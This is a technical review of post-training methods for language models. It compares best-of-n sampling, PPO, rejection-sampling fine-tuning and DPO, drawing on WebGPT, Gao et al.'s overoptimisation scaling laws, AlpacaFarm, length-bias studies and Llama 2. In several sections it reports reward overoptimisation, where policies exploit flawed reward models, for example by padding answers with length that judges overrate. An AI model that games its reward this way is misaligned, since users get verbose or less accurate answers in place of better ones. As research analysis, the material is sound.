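The formula is exact only in the limit where no single answer has appreciable probability. For a real language model, it is an upper bound. Beirami and colleagues showed that the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the model's most likely answer. If no answer has a probability above one in a million, the error at n = 64 is at most 0.008 nats, which is negligible. For short answers, the formula can be badly wrong. If there are two equally likely answers, one better than the other, the true divergence never exceeds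 log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. Beirami and colleagues found that the formula was already loose at an n of about 20 for the prompt "What is the capital of France?" Studies that use the formula therefore tend to overstate how far best-of-n moves from the original model, and so understate its quality at a given distance.

WebGPT's answers are long, so 3.17 nats should be close to the actual KL divergence of best-of-64 from the model it samples. OpenAI stopped PPO training of the 175-billion-parameter model at about 12 nats. That is nearly four times the divergence of best-of-64, but PPO gained less than half as much. Best-of-n would need roughly 440,000 attempts per question to reach 12 nats.

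### The curves of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

WebGPT provides one data point for RL and a few for best-of-n. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how quality changes with KL divergence for both methods. They needed too many measurements to pay for human labels, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They set aside 10% of the labels for testing and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised an SFT model against a proxy, using PPO or best-of-n, and scored the results with the gold model.

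They wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence and found that two curves fitted the gold score R:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

RL: R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

The coefficients α and β differ between the methods and can depend on the size of the reward model. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how fast overoptimisation reduces the gain. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) with a gold score of α²/(4β). The RL curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). The RL formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails very close to the starting model.

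Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it held when they then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. Larger reward models had a smaller β under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, which means less overoptimisation. Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

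RL reached its peak, and declined from it, at much higher KL than best-of-n. KL counts all changes to the model's distribution, including those with no effect on reward, so this difference doesn't show that PPO optimises less at every stage of training. If a model started to phrase its answers differently without making them better or worse, its KL would rise and its reward would stay the same. A small but well-aimed change could alter its behaviour a great deal while adding little KL. Best-of-n only reweights the starting model's answers by rank, so it makes no incidental changes like that rephrasing. PPO changes the weights repeatedly, with each update starting from the result of the last, and without a penalty its KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

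Gao and colleagues therefore also compared the methods at equal proxy score, which both directly optimise. The methods looked much more alike on this measure. RL at first needed a larger rise in proxy score to reach the same gold score, but its gold score eventually peaked higher than that of best-of-n. This is evidence against treating WebGPT's result as a general rule. PPO may get more out of a reward model than best-of-n can, given enough optimisation and a good stopping point.

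There are two reasons for caution about that higher peak. The gold standard was a reward model from the same family as the proxies, so it may have shared some of their errors. Gao and colleagues also mostly used default PPO settings, with no explicit KL penalty. When they added one, the proxy score at a given KL went up but the gold score did not, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. They warn that this result could depend on the hyperparameters.

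### How close best-of-n comes to the optimum

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) notes that experiments often find best-of-n ahead of KL-regularised RL on win rate at a given KL. A small lead is expected, because KL-regularised RL optimises mean reward rather than win rate. But if PPO also has a lower mean reward than best-of-n at the same KL, measured by the reward it was trained on, then it has not reached the optimum of its own objective. The gain from reaching that optimum can also be worked out from theory.

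If the rewards of the reference model's answers follow a normal distribution, the KL-regularised optimum shifts the whole distribution upward. A shift of t standard deviations gives a KL divergence of t²/2 nats from the reference model, so the highest possible gain at a given KL is √(2 · KL) standard deviations. Under the same assumption, the gain from best-of-n, in standard deviations, is the average of the highest of n standard normal draws.

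Gui and colleagues derive a different optimum for win rate. It weights an answer of rank u in proportion to e^(cu), where c depends on the KL allowed. The last column of the table comes from their result.

| n | KL (nats) | Mean reward gain, best-of-n | Highest gain at that KL | Win rate, best-of-n | Highest win rate at that KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 80.0% | 80.4% |
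| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.92 | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.34 | 2.52 | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Best-of-n achieves more than 90% of the highest mean reward possible at the same KL divergence from the reference model, and nearly all of the highest possible win rate. A perfect RL algorithm held to that KL could therefore improve on it only slightly. It could still do better by moving further from the reference model, since reaching 12 nats with best-of-n is impractical.

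Two methods with nearly equal scores can give different answers, as in the earlier example with answers A, B and C. When there are many possible answers, however, the distributions converge. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) reports numerical tests with more than 1,000 possible outcomes, where the divergence between the two never exceeded 0.01 nats for n up to 1,000. It also proves that the methods become equivalent in the limit, but under strong assumptions about how the model generates text. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) studies a more realistic case where each token can depend on earlier ones.

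These results concern the reward that the methods optimise, which in practice is only a proxy. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) compares procedures that draw answers from a reference model and score them. No such procedure can beat best-of-n on win rate by more than a constant or logarithmic factor, but more sophisticated ones can do better on mean reward.

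Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-standard-and-proxy experiment on newer, larger models. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label up to 300,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the labels. For each of 128 test prompts, they drew 8,192 answers from a fixed model and applied either best-of-n, with n up to 8,192, or the exponential reweighting that defines the KL-regularised optimum.

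With M preference labels, the best gold score under either method rose roughly in line with √(log M). For proxies trained on noiseless labels, this formula explained between 97% and 99% of the variation whichever method the team used. In their theoretical model, the gain over the reference model can't exceed

σ · √(2 · min(KL, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond a certain KL, only more labels can raise this limit, and it applies to any method of using them. This supports the idea that the information in the labels matters more than the choice between best-of-n and RL. But Aouad and colleagues reweighted existing samples and trained no policy. They compared best-of-n with the target of RL rather than with what PPO or GRPO achieves, and they leave policy training to future work.

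### Larger reward models help best-of-n more

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) started from an SFT version of GLM4-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, and trained policies with PPO against reward models of 9 and 32 billion parameters. They measured accuracy on benchmarks, mainly of mathematics, science and coding, where responses are judged against known answers rather than by another reward model.

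The SFT model averaged 50.7% across five benchmarks. PPO with four samples per prompt raised the average to 52.3% with the smaller reward model and 53.5% with the larger one, which was more than three times the size. With 16 samples per prompt, the averages were 53.0% and 53.6%. The larger reward model therefore added at most 1.2 points under PPO. GRPO gave almost the same results, between 52.0% and 53.9%, so the shortfall was not specific to PPO.

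Hou and colleagues also used the same reward models for best-of-n on four reasoning benchmarks, and accuracy improved considerably more than with PPO. The SFT model sometimes produced good answers that the reward models could identify, but PPO did not train the policy to produce them reliably. During PPO training, the reward kept rising while most benchmark scores levelled off early.

Hou and colleagues attribute this to errors in the reward model or weaknesses in the training algorithm, but their experiments don't separate the two. Reward-model errors also affect best-of-n, but it stays close to the SFT model, where the scores are more reliable. Best-of-n also uses more compute at test time, since the PPO model answers each question only once. The comparison shows how much of the reward model's usable information PPO didn't capture, but it can't show that another way of training a single-answer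 model would have captured more.

### When repeated sampling costs more than training

The obvious objection to best-of-n is that it costs n times as much on every query, whereas a developer pays for RL training once. If training costs C and one answer costs c, best-of-n becomes the more expensive choice after

Q = C / ((n − 1) · c) queries

Both methods need the reward model, so the compute used to train it cancels out. The formula also leaves out the compute used to score the answers, which is small when each answer takes many steps of browsing.

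WebGPT's published settings allow a rough estimate of the compute used in reinforcement learning. PPO ran for 18 iterations on the largest model, with 256 parallel environments and 256 steps in each, or about 1.18 million steps. A step is one command or one piece of an answer. In training, each step also requires passes through the reference model and the value function, and updates to two networks. If a training step therefore takes ten times as much compute as generating the same text, the whole run used as much compute as generating 11.8 million steps. Suppose answering a question takes 50 steps, including browsing.

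On these assumptions best-of-64 takes an extra 63 × 50 = 3,150 steps per query, so PPO takes fewer steps in total, including training, after about 3,700 queries. But best-of-64 also gives better answers than PPO, so a fairer comparison uses the n at which best-of-n only matches PPO. If the gain grows with n as it does for normally distributed rewards, best-of-4 would achieve 44% of best-of-64's lead in reward points. That corresponds to a preference rate of 58%, the same as PPO's. Best-of-4 takes an extra 150 steps per query, which raises the break-even point to about 79,000 queries. Ten PPO runs instead of one, to allow for tuning, would raise it to about 790,000.

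The step counts are known, but the factor of ten, the 50 steps and the growth of the gain with n are guesses, so these figures could easily be off by several times. A popular product would still pass any of them quickly, so the objection is right about deployment. By this estimate, PPO in WebGPT made a single attempt about as good as the best of four attempts chosen by the reward model.

With a fixed inference budget, a developer can also choose between running a larger model and drawing more samples from a smaller one. Nakano and colleagues found that it was usually efficient to use some best-of-n sampling, but not too much. The efficient combinations included best-of-4 for a 760-million-parameter model, best-of-16 for a 13-billion-parameter model and best-of-64 for the largest model. The researchers saw RL as useful mainly where inference compute was more limited.

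Sampling can also take fewer than n answers per query. Beirami and colleagues analyse rewind-and-repeat, which draws answers one at a time until one reaches a set score. If a quarter of the model's answers reach that score, the procedure needs four draws on average and, assuming no ties, has a win rate of 87.5%, compared with 80% for best-of-4. It also moves further from the reference model, by 1.39 nats rather than 0.64. Best-of-7 has the same win rate and moves only 1.09 nats, but it takes seven draws. RFT avoids repeated sampling at inference time.

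How long a trained model stays in use also matters. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out that when preferences change, best-of-n needs only a new reward model, while RL requires retraining the policy. The 79,000 queries in the example would have to arrive before the next change. A consumer chatbot would easily reach that number, but a specialised tool with a few hundred queries a day and frequently revised guidelines might never reach it between revisions.

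## Seven uses of one set of preference labels in AlpacaFarm

InstructGPT's PPO models benefited from preference labels that the SFT baseline hardly used, and WebGPT compared PPO with best-of-n sampling only on web browsing. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) later made a broader comparison on ordinary instructions. The Stanford team trained one SFT model, collected one set of preference labels on its answers and used those labels in seven ways. PPO performed best, but SFT alone accounted for more than three-quarters of PPO's gain over the pretrained model, and best-of-n sampling achieved more than half of the rest. PPO's lead over best-of-n was less than twice its margin of error.

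### One starting model and seven methods

The team started from LLaMA 7B, an open pretrained model from Meta, and took its instructions from Alpaca, an earlier Stanford dataset. It fine-tuned LLaMA on 10,000 demonstrations to produce the SFT model. To collect preference labels, it had this model write two answers to each of another 10,000 instructions, and an annotator chose the better one. The team kept 20,000 unlabelled instructions for methods that sample new answers, and 2,000 for tuning.

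The team collected these labels twice. For the human version, it chose the 16 of 34 candidate crowdworkers who agreed most often with the researchers, and paid about $3,000 for the labels. For the simulated version, it used 13 annotators made by giving different prompts to GPT-4, ChatGPT and text-davinci-003, at about $6 per 1,000 labels. To imitate human inconsistency, it also replaced a random half of the simulated labels with coin tosses, which flipped about 25% of all the simulated labels.

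The test set had 805 instructions from five public collections. Judges compared each model's answer with one from text-davinci-003, OpenAI's PPO-trained model. Crowdworkers judged the models trained on human labels, and the simulated annotators, with the random flips turned off, judged those trained on simulated labels.

DPO and two simpler methods use the labelled pairs directly. Binary FeedME adapts OpenAI's FeedME by running SFT on the preferred answer in each pair. Binary reward conditioning runs SFT on both answers, each marked as preferred or not preferred, and gives the model the "preferred" marker at test time.

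The other four methods use a reward model trained on the pairs: PPO, best-of-n sampling from the SFT model, expert iteration and Quark. Expert iteration here is a single round of RFT on best-of-n answers. Quark repeatedly samples answers, groups them by score and fine-tunes on the top group, with a KL penalty.

This design fixes the main problem with the InstructGPT comparison, because every method has the same labels and starting model, and the training instructions come from the same dataset at every stage. But PPO, expert iteration and Quark could sample answers to 20,000 unlabelled instructions that the three direct methods never saw, and best-of-n takes more compute for every answer. The team made at least three tuning runs per method, and acknowledged that more careful tuning might change how PPO compares with expert iteration and Quark.

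### Win rates against text-davinci-003

The team did not train every method on human labels. It left out Quark and reward conditioning because they had done poorly in simulation.

| Method | Win rate, human labels and judges | Win rate, simulated labels and judges | Average answer length in characters, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, no post-training | 6.5 ± 0.9% | 11.3 ± 1.1% | 950 |
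| SFT on 10,000 demonstrations | 44.3 ± 1.7% | 36.7 ± 1.7% | 278 |
| SFT on 52,000 demonstrations | 40.7 ± 1.7% | 39.2 ± 1.7% | 383 |
| Binary reward conditioning | Not run | 32.4 ± 1.6% | Not run |
| Quark | Not run | 35.6 ± 1.7% | Not run |
| Binary FeedME | 37.9 ± 1.7% | 36.6 ± 1.7% | 371 |
| Expert iteration | 45.7 ± 1.7% | 41.9 ± 1.7% | 458 (n = 16) |
| Best-of-n | 50.7 ± 1.8% | 45.0 ± 1.7% | 565 (n = 16) |
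| DPO | Not run | 46.8 ± 1.7% | Not run |
| PPO | 55.1 ± 1.7% | 46.8 ± 1.8% | 683 (40 steps), 624 (80 steps) |

Dubois and colleagues label the best-of-n row "best-of-1024", but the human win rate in that row probably comes from best-of-16. Elsewhere, they report a 51% human win rate for best-of-16 and call it the best result without PPO. Their list of answer lengths for human labels also stops at best-of-128. Generating 16 samples per answer is affordable in some products where 1,024 would cost too much.

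The gain from LLaMA to PPO divides as follows:

| Step | Human labels and judges | Simulated labels and judges |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA to SFT | 37.8 points (78%) | 25.4 points (72%) |
| SFT to best-of-n | 6.4 points (13%) | 8.3 points (23%) |
| Best-of-n to PPO | 4.4 points (9%) | 1.8 points (5%) |
| Total | 48.6 points | 35.5 points |

These shares depend on the scale used to measure the gain. A point of win rate is harder to gain near 0% than near 50%, so win rates understate SFT's contribution. Converting the human results to reward points under the Bradley–Terry model raises SFT's share to 85% and lowers best-of-n's to 9% and PPO's to 6%.

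They also depend on the order of the steps. PPO started from the SFT model and did not use best-of-n, so its own gain over SFT was 10.8 points. The split shows that 6.4 points of that gain, or 59%, were available without changing any weights.

More demonstrations would not have produced the rest of the gain. When the team fine-tuned LLaMA on all 52,000 Alpaca examples instead of 10,000, its win rate fell by 3.6 points with human judges and rose by 2.5 with simulated ones. Neither change is much larger than the noise. After the first 10,000 demonstrations, 10,000 preference labels helped more than 42,000 extra demonstrations of the same kind, provided that the developer used the labels well.

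### How firm is PPO's lead?

The errors in the table match the standard error of a proportion measured on 805 instructions. If the errors for PPO and best-of-n are independent, the standard error of their difference is √(1.7² + 1.8²), or about 2.5 points. PPO's lead of 4.4 points with human labels is 1.8 standard errors, with a 95% interval of about −0.5 to 9.3 points. If the methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Comparing the two models instruction by instruction would probably give a narrower interval, because some instructions are hard for both.

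PPO's gain over SFT is 4.5 standard errors, and best-of-n's is 2.6. This is good evidence that a reward model trained on these labels improves answers, but there is weaker evidence that using it for PPO improves them more than using it for best-of-n.

In simulation, PPO leads best-of-n by only 1.8 points, less than one standard error, and ties with DPO. Even that lead may overstate PPO's advantage. Best-of-n worked best with about 16 samples, so if the simulated result uses 1,024, it comes from well past the peak. The team stopped PPO close to its own peak, after 40 to 80 of a planned 390 steps.

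DPO matched PPO without training a separate reward model, which also casts doubt on one of the paper's conclusions. Dubois and colleagues suggest that training such a model may be important, because FeedME and reward conditioning did no better than SFT.

A simpler possible explanation for FeedME's failure is that its training answers were hardly selected. The better of two SFT answers beats a third with probability 2/3, and the worse one with probability 1/3. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, the answers marked as preferred beat a new SFT answer 0.75 × 2/3 + 0.25 × 1/3 = 58% of the time, so even a model that copied them perfectly would be only slightly better than its starting point. This doesn't explain why FeedME fell 6.4 points below SFT with human labels, but sampling temperature may have contributed. AlpacaFarm drew the training answers at a temperature of 1.0 but tested its models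 at 0.7, which makes answers less random, so FeedME may have been imitating answers worse than those SFT gave in the test.

### Why expert iteration falls short of its own training data

In AlpacaFarm, expert iteration trailed best-of-n by 5.0 points with human labels and 3.1 points in simulation, though in the ideal case the two would match. With human labels, expert iteration gained only 1.4 points over SFT, which is within the noise.

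Judging by answer length, the fine-tuned model seems to have only partly learned the distribution of best-of-n answers. With human labels, answers averaged 278 characters for SFT, 565 for best-of-16 and 458 for the model trained on best-of-16 picks, which therefore closed 63% of the gap in length. In simulation, it closed 62% of that gap and achieved 63% of best-of-n's gain in win rate. Length is a crude measure of a distribution and is also affected by temperature, but unlike win rate, it doesn't depend on a judge.

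There are good reasons why imitation achieves only part of the possible gain. The SFT loss raises the probability of every token in a chosen answer, including those that would have been the same in a rejected one, so most of the training signal is unrelated to why the reward model preferred that answer. Expert iteration also discards 15 of every 16 answers, an inefficiency that Gui and colleagues blamed for their own small gain from this kind of fine-tuning.

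PPO also used far fewer samples than expert iteration. Expert iteration generated 16 answers for each of 20,000 instructions, or 320,000 in total, which took about four hours on a machine with eight A100 chips. PPO draws 512 answers per step, so it had sampled about 20,000 after 40 steps and 41,000 after 80, in less than two hours. With at most about an eighth as many samples, PPO beat expert iteration by 9.4 points under human judges, or 3.9 standard errors. This is the strongest evidence in AlpacaFarm that the choice of algorithm matters, because both methods start from the same model, use the same reward model and instructions, and give a single answer at test time.

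AlpacaFarm doesn't show that RL is necessary, because its main results use only one round of expert iteration, and more rounds might have narrowed the gap with PPO. DPO also matched PPO in simulation without drawing any new samples.

### Noisy labels and the reversal

The ranking of PPO and best-of-n also depended on the source of the labels. Dubois and colleagues repeated the experiment using a single GPT-4 prompt both to label the data and to judge the outputs. Best-of-1024 then did much better than PPO, whereas PPO had done better with human labels.

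GPT-4 was far more consistent than the crowdworkers. A new human label disagreed with the majority of three others 35% of the time, compared with 10% for the single GPT-4 prompt. The rate for the simulated annotators was 43% with random flips and 26% without them. The basic GPT-4 prompt agreed with the human majority 65% of the time and a single human did so 66% of the time, so GPT-4 was not obviously a worse judge of quality.

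With consistent labels, the reward model can more easily learn the judge's preferences, and a developer can keep optimising against the reward model. Win rates under these labels rose with more samples or more PPO steps, with no sign of overoptimisation. Best-of-1024 picks the highest-scoring of 1,024 responses, so it benefits most when high scores are reliable. With human labels or noisy simulated ones, win rates rose and then fell, which means much of that sampling was wasted or harmful.

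In further tests with best-of-n, the team identified random label flips as the main cause of overoptimisation in simulation. Without flips, win rates kept rising with n, whether the labels came from one GPT-4 prompt or all 13 annotators. The team chose a flip rate of 25% because it was the lowest tested rate at which win rates eventually fell, so the simulator resembles human data partly by design. The team's explanation for overoptimisation on human data, that inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model, is plausible but still a hypothesis.

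Random errors in the reward model's scores cannot fully explain why quality falls with more samples. If quality and the errors were independent and normally distributed, drawing more samples would still improve the chosen answer on average, only more slowly. Quality falls only if the highest-scoring answers share some flaw that the reward model overrates. Noisy labels may make this more likely, because a reward model can learn a simple feature such as length from poor data more easily than accuracy.

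The reversal has a limitation too. Because the same GPT-4 prompt labelled the training pairs and judged the results, the experiment shows that best-of-1024 is better at satisfying GPT-4, and humans might have disagreed. The team did ask crowdworkers to judge PPO models trained on each source of labels:

| Source of PPO's preference labels | Human win rate |
|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 55% |
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
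| 13 simulated annotators with 25% flips | 43% |
| No labels (the SFT model) | 44% |

PPO trained on the noisy simulated labels produced no improvement that people could notice. Changing the source of the labels shifted PPO's human win rate by 12 points, nearly three times the gap between PPO and best-of-n, so a developer in this setting would have gained more from better labels than from a better algorithm.

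### Longer answers

Nearly every successful method in AlpacaFarm made the answers longer. SFT answers averaged 278 characters, while best-of-16 answers averaged 565 with human labels and 570 with simulated ones. PPO answers averaged 683 characters after 40 steps with human labels and 637 after 20 steps with simulated ones. The paper's main text gives PPO's average as 637 tokens, but the appendix shows that the unit should be characters.

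When asked for the five most common causes of stress, the SFT model listed work, money, relationships, health and family in one sentence. The PPO model gave a numbered list and explained each cause. Many users would prefer that, but extra length also leaves room for mistakes. When asked "Who made Berlin?", the SFT model answered that the German people did, while the PPO model trained on human labels gave a short history that wrongly called Otto von Bismarck the city's mayor. Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind the project, acknowledged not knowing how much of the gain came from style rather than correctness.

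The judges preferred longer answers strongly enough that length could affect comparisons between methods. When two answers differed in length, crowdworkers chose the longer one 62% of the time and simulated annotators 64%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, PPO's and SFT's human win rates against text-davinci-003 imply that PPO would beat SFT in 61% of direct comparisons. A judge who chose the longer answer 62% of the time, regardless of quality, would produce about the same result. However, longer answers are often better, so the 62% does not measure bias alone.

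ChatGPT's results show how much a length limit can change a ranking. The team told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters, and crowdworkers gave it a win rate of 52.9%, lower than PPO's 55.1%. On AlpacaEval, a later benchmark with slightly different simulated judges, ChatGPT had no length limit and scored 89%, while the PPO model scored 44%.

But length can't explain all of PPO's advantage. The base model wrote the longest answers and won only 6.5% of comparisons. FeedME and the SFT model trained on 52,000 demonstrations both wrote answers about 100 characters longer than the main SFT model's, but crowdworkers liked them less. With human labels, best-of-128 answers averaged 680 characters, almost the same as PPO's after 40 steps. Yet best-of-128 can't have scored more than about 51%, since the team reports that as the best result without PPO.

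### A reward for length alone

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, tested the role of length directly by replacing the reward model with a formula:

R(y) = 1 − |length(y) / L − 1|

Here L is a target length, which they set between 120 and 250 tokens depending on the dataset. An answer of exactly that length gets a reward of 1, regardless of its content. They ran PPO with this reward and with an ordinary reward model on three sets of preference data: WebGPT's questions, technical questions from Stack Exchange, and a synthetic dialogue dataset called RLCD. All the models were versions of LLaMA 7B, and for WebGPT and RLCD they started from AlpacaFarm's SFT model. AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators judged the answers, so the results are directly relevant to the simulated column above.

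| Win rate against SFT | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longest of 8 SFT answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The length-only reward reproduced three-quarters of PPO's gain over SFT on WebGPT and all of it on the other two datasets. In these experiments, thousands of preference labels therefore added little or nothing to the gain a developer could have got by choosing a target length.

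Length alone does not explain the judges' preferences, though. On WebGPT, the length-only model's answers averaged 118 tokens, compared with 141 for the longest of eight SFT answers, and the judges still preferred the shorter ones. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty helped. A model can lengthen its answers by repeating itself, but this takes it far from the SFT model, so the penalty favors adding detail instead. Without the penalty, the length-only model's win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

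PPO's lead over the longest-of-8 baseline is some evidence that the RL step contributed something that selection did not. The comparison isn't clean, because PPO optimized for a target length while the baseline used the longest of the eight answers, however rambling.

Singhal and colleagues also compared the SFT and ordinary PPO models on answers of similar length, sorted into 20-token bands. Within these bands, 2% of the PPO model's reward gain remained on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack Exchange.

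The reward models were a large part of the problem. On WebGPT, the reward model predicted 61.5% of the human choices, while always picking the longer answer predicted 55.7%. When the researchers balanced the Stack Exchange data so that the preferred answer was no more likely to be the longer one, PPO's answers fell to 148 tokens on average, shorter than SFT's 203. The judges preferred these answers to those of standard PPO 57% of the time. So PPO can improve answers while shortening them if the labels reward something other than length that it can learn. On WebGPT, however, the same balancing reduced the reward model's accuracy to 52.6%, barely better than chance.

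### Correcting the judge for length

Researchers can also remove the effect of length from the evaluation. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, did this for AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline. They fitted a regression to the judge's choices:

P(model's answer preferred) = σ(a + b · tanh(ΔL / s) + c · g)

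Here a is the model's overall strength, ΔL is the difference in length between its answer and the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The coefficient b measures how much length affects the judge's choices for this model. The last term adjusts for the difficulty g of each instruction. Setting ΔL to zero estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were the same length.

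Before this correction, a model's developers could change its score substantially with one sentence in the prompt. GPT-4 Turbo scored 22.9% against its own standard answers when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. The correction narrowed this range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. The corrected rankings also agreed better with Chatbot Arena, where users vote on anonymous models' answers. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

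The models that lost the most places were open ones trained with RLHF, which suggests that their earlier scores had overstated what RLHF added. Snorkel AI's *Data development* describes one such case. The company's reward model had favoured long answers, and the correction lowered its language model's score from 34.9 to 30.0. RLHF does not always have this effect. OpenAI also used it for GPT-4, which rose eight places.

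Length control can also remove real improvements. If RL teaches a model to include a useful explanation that SFT left out, the regression may attribute part of that improvement to length. The correction applies only to the benchmark score, so a developer who trains against an uncorrected reward model will still get long answers. Interconnects' *RLHF roundup* describes later PPO models that were still "extremely yappy" even though they scored highly on the length-controlled benchmark.

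## Rejection sampling and PPO in Llama 2, and later staged recipes

In AlpacaFarm, one round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) fell well short of PPO. Meta used several rounds of RFT to train Llama 2-Chat, the chat version of its open Llama 2 models, and added PPO only at the end. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the model had overtaken ChatGPT before PPO, as scored by Meta's own reward models. PPO improved it further, but the paper reports no test of whether another round of RFT would have done the same.

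Later developers split post-training into separate stages, and some published scores after each one. Those scores are useful, but the gain credited to a stage depends on which stages came before it.

### Meta's five rounds

Meta trained Llama 2-Chat in sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters, starting with SFT. It used demonstrations from its own contractors instead of millions of examples from public datasets, and stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540. The researchers then compared 180 human-written answers with samples from the SFT model and found that the samples were often just as good. More demonstrations of that quality would have improved the model little, so Meta moved its annotation effort to preference labels.

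Meta eventually collected about 1.4 million preference comparisons, roughly 50 for every demonstration. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between answers from two versions of the model and recorded how much better the chosen answer was. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. Each correctly predicted just under two-thirds of the held-out choices in its own domain. When annotators had rated one answer "significantly better", accuracy rose to 81% for helpfulness and 94% for safety.

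As the labels arrived in weekly batches, Meta trained better reward models and used them to produce new versions of the chat model, named RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. The names are a little misleading, because Meta used only RFT through V4. In each round, Meta sampled K answers per prompt from the latest model and used the reward model to choose among them. After V4, Meta ran PPO starting from the RFT checkpoint.

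The fresh labels also helped keep the reward models accurate as Llama 2-Chat's answers changed between versions. Meta kept labelling answers from its latest models, whereas AlpacaFarm labelled only its SFT model's answers. Touvron and colleagues checked for overoptimisation by scoring their models with a second, more general reward model trained on public data. They saw no sign of it and suggest that the repeated updates may have helped.

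### Breadth and depth

Touvron and colleagues describe two main differences between RFT and PPO. RFT generates K answers to each prompt, while their PPO set-up generates one (breadth). PPO also samples from the model as updated by the previous step, while a round of RFT samples only from the model that started the round (depth).

Breadth helps find good answers that are rare. If the model gives a good answer 5% of the time, 20 draws will include at least one 64% of the time. Depth helps because once PPO has made the good answer more common, later samples can include improvements on it that the original model would almost never have written.

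Meta ran PPO for 200 to 400 iterations, each with 512 answers and eight weight updates, so a run sampled about 102,000 to 205,000 answers in total. By the end of a 400-iteration run, the model generating the answers had been updated about 3,200 times. At about 330 seconds per iteration, a run with the 70-billion-parameter model took between 18 and 37 hours.

Repeating RFT gives it depth too, because each round starts from a better model. If fine-tuning copied the selected answers perfectly and the reward stayed the same, five rounds of best-of-10 would be equivalent to best-of-100,000 from the starting model, but would need only 50 draws per prompt. Touvron and colleagues accordingly say that their repeated updates made the difference between RFT and PPO less pronounced.

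PPO still differs from rejection sampling in that it generates new samples far more often and also learns from low-scoring answers. Meta's procedure changes too many things at once to show whether these differences matter, so answering that requires controlled tests of RFT against RL.

### What a round of selection can gain

To see how much RFT might gain, Meta drew up to 100 answers to each training prompt and plotted the maximum and median reward. The maximum is the reward of the answer RFT would train on, and the median is the reward of a typical answer, so the gap between them is the potential gain from a round of RFT. The gap widens with more samples because the maximum rises while the median stays the same.

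The gap widens slowly as the number of samples grows. If the rewards follow a normal distribution, it averages 1.5 standard deviations with 10 samples, 2.0 with 30 and 2.5 with 100. Each additional half a standard deviation requires about three times as many samples.

The real gain is probably smaller, for two reasons. The gap is measured in reward-model points, and some of it comes from the reward model's errors. If half the variation in scores comes from errors unrelated to quality, so does half the gap. Fine-tuning also copies its training answers imperfectly, as it did in AlpacaFarm.

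The sampling temperature also affects the gap, because a higher temperature makes the answers more varied. Meta found that the best temperature changed during training. For a model that had already been through RLHF, it was between 1.2 and 1.3 when drawing 10 to 100 samples. That fits WebGPT, where RL also made the model's answers less varied. A developer who kept the original temperature would gain less from each round.

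Repeated selection also had a side effect. Up to V3, Meta trained each version only on samples from the version before it, and V3 was worse than its predecessors at writing lines that rhyme. Touvron and colleagues noticed this by reading its poems, and they give no measurements. They did not establish the cause, but the training procedure may explain it. Meta started each new version from the base model, so a skill had to appear in the selected answers to be passed on. If V2 rarely rhymed well, or if rhyme had little effect on the reward model's scores, V3 would have had few good examples to learn from.

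To fix this, Meta added the best samples from all earlier versions to the training data for later versions. Touvron and colleagues report that this solved the problem and considerably improved performance, but they again give no figures. This kind of fix is easy with RFT because its training data is a collection of answers that a developer can keep and add to.

Only the 70-billion-parameter model produced samples for RFT, and Meta trained the smaller models on its best answers. For the smaller models, this stage was more like SFT on a stronger model's demonstrations than RFT on their own samples, so their results can't show what the latter would have achieved. Touvron and colleagues left the effect of this distillation to future work.

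### How much of the climb came before PPO

Meta tracked its progress from the SFT versions through the RLHF versions by plotting the share of prompts on which a judge preferred its model's answer to ChatGPT's. It used 1,586 safety prompts and 584 helpfulness prompts. One judge was Meta's own pair of reward models, and the other was GPT-4.

The reward models scored Llama 2-Chat above ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety after V3. Meta had not yet used PPO, so all of the improvement from the SFT model to parity with ChatGPT came from rejection-sampling fine-tuning and the growing supply of labels. With GPT-4 as the judge, the final version won more than 60% of comparisons, a smaller lead than it had under the reward models. Touvron and colleagues give no figures for the other versions in their text.

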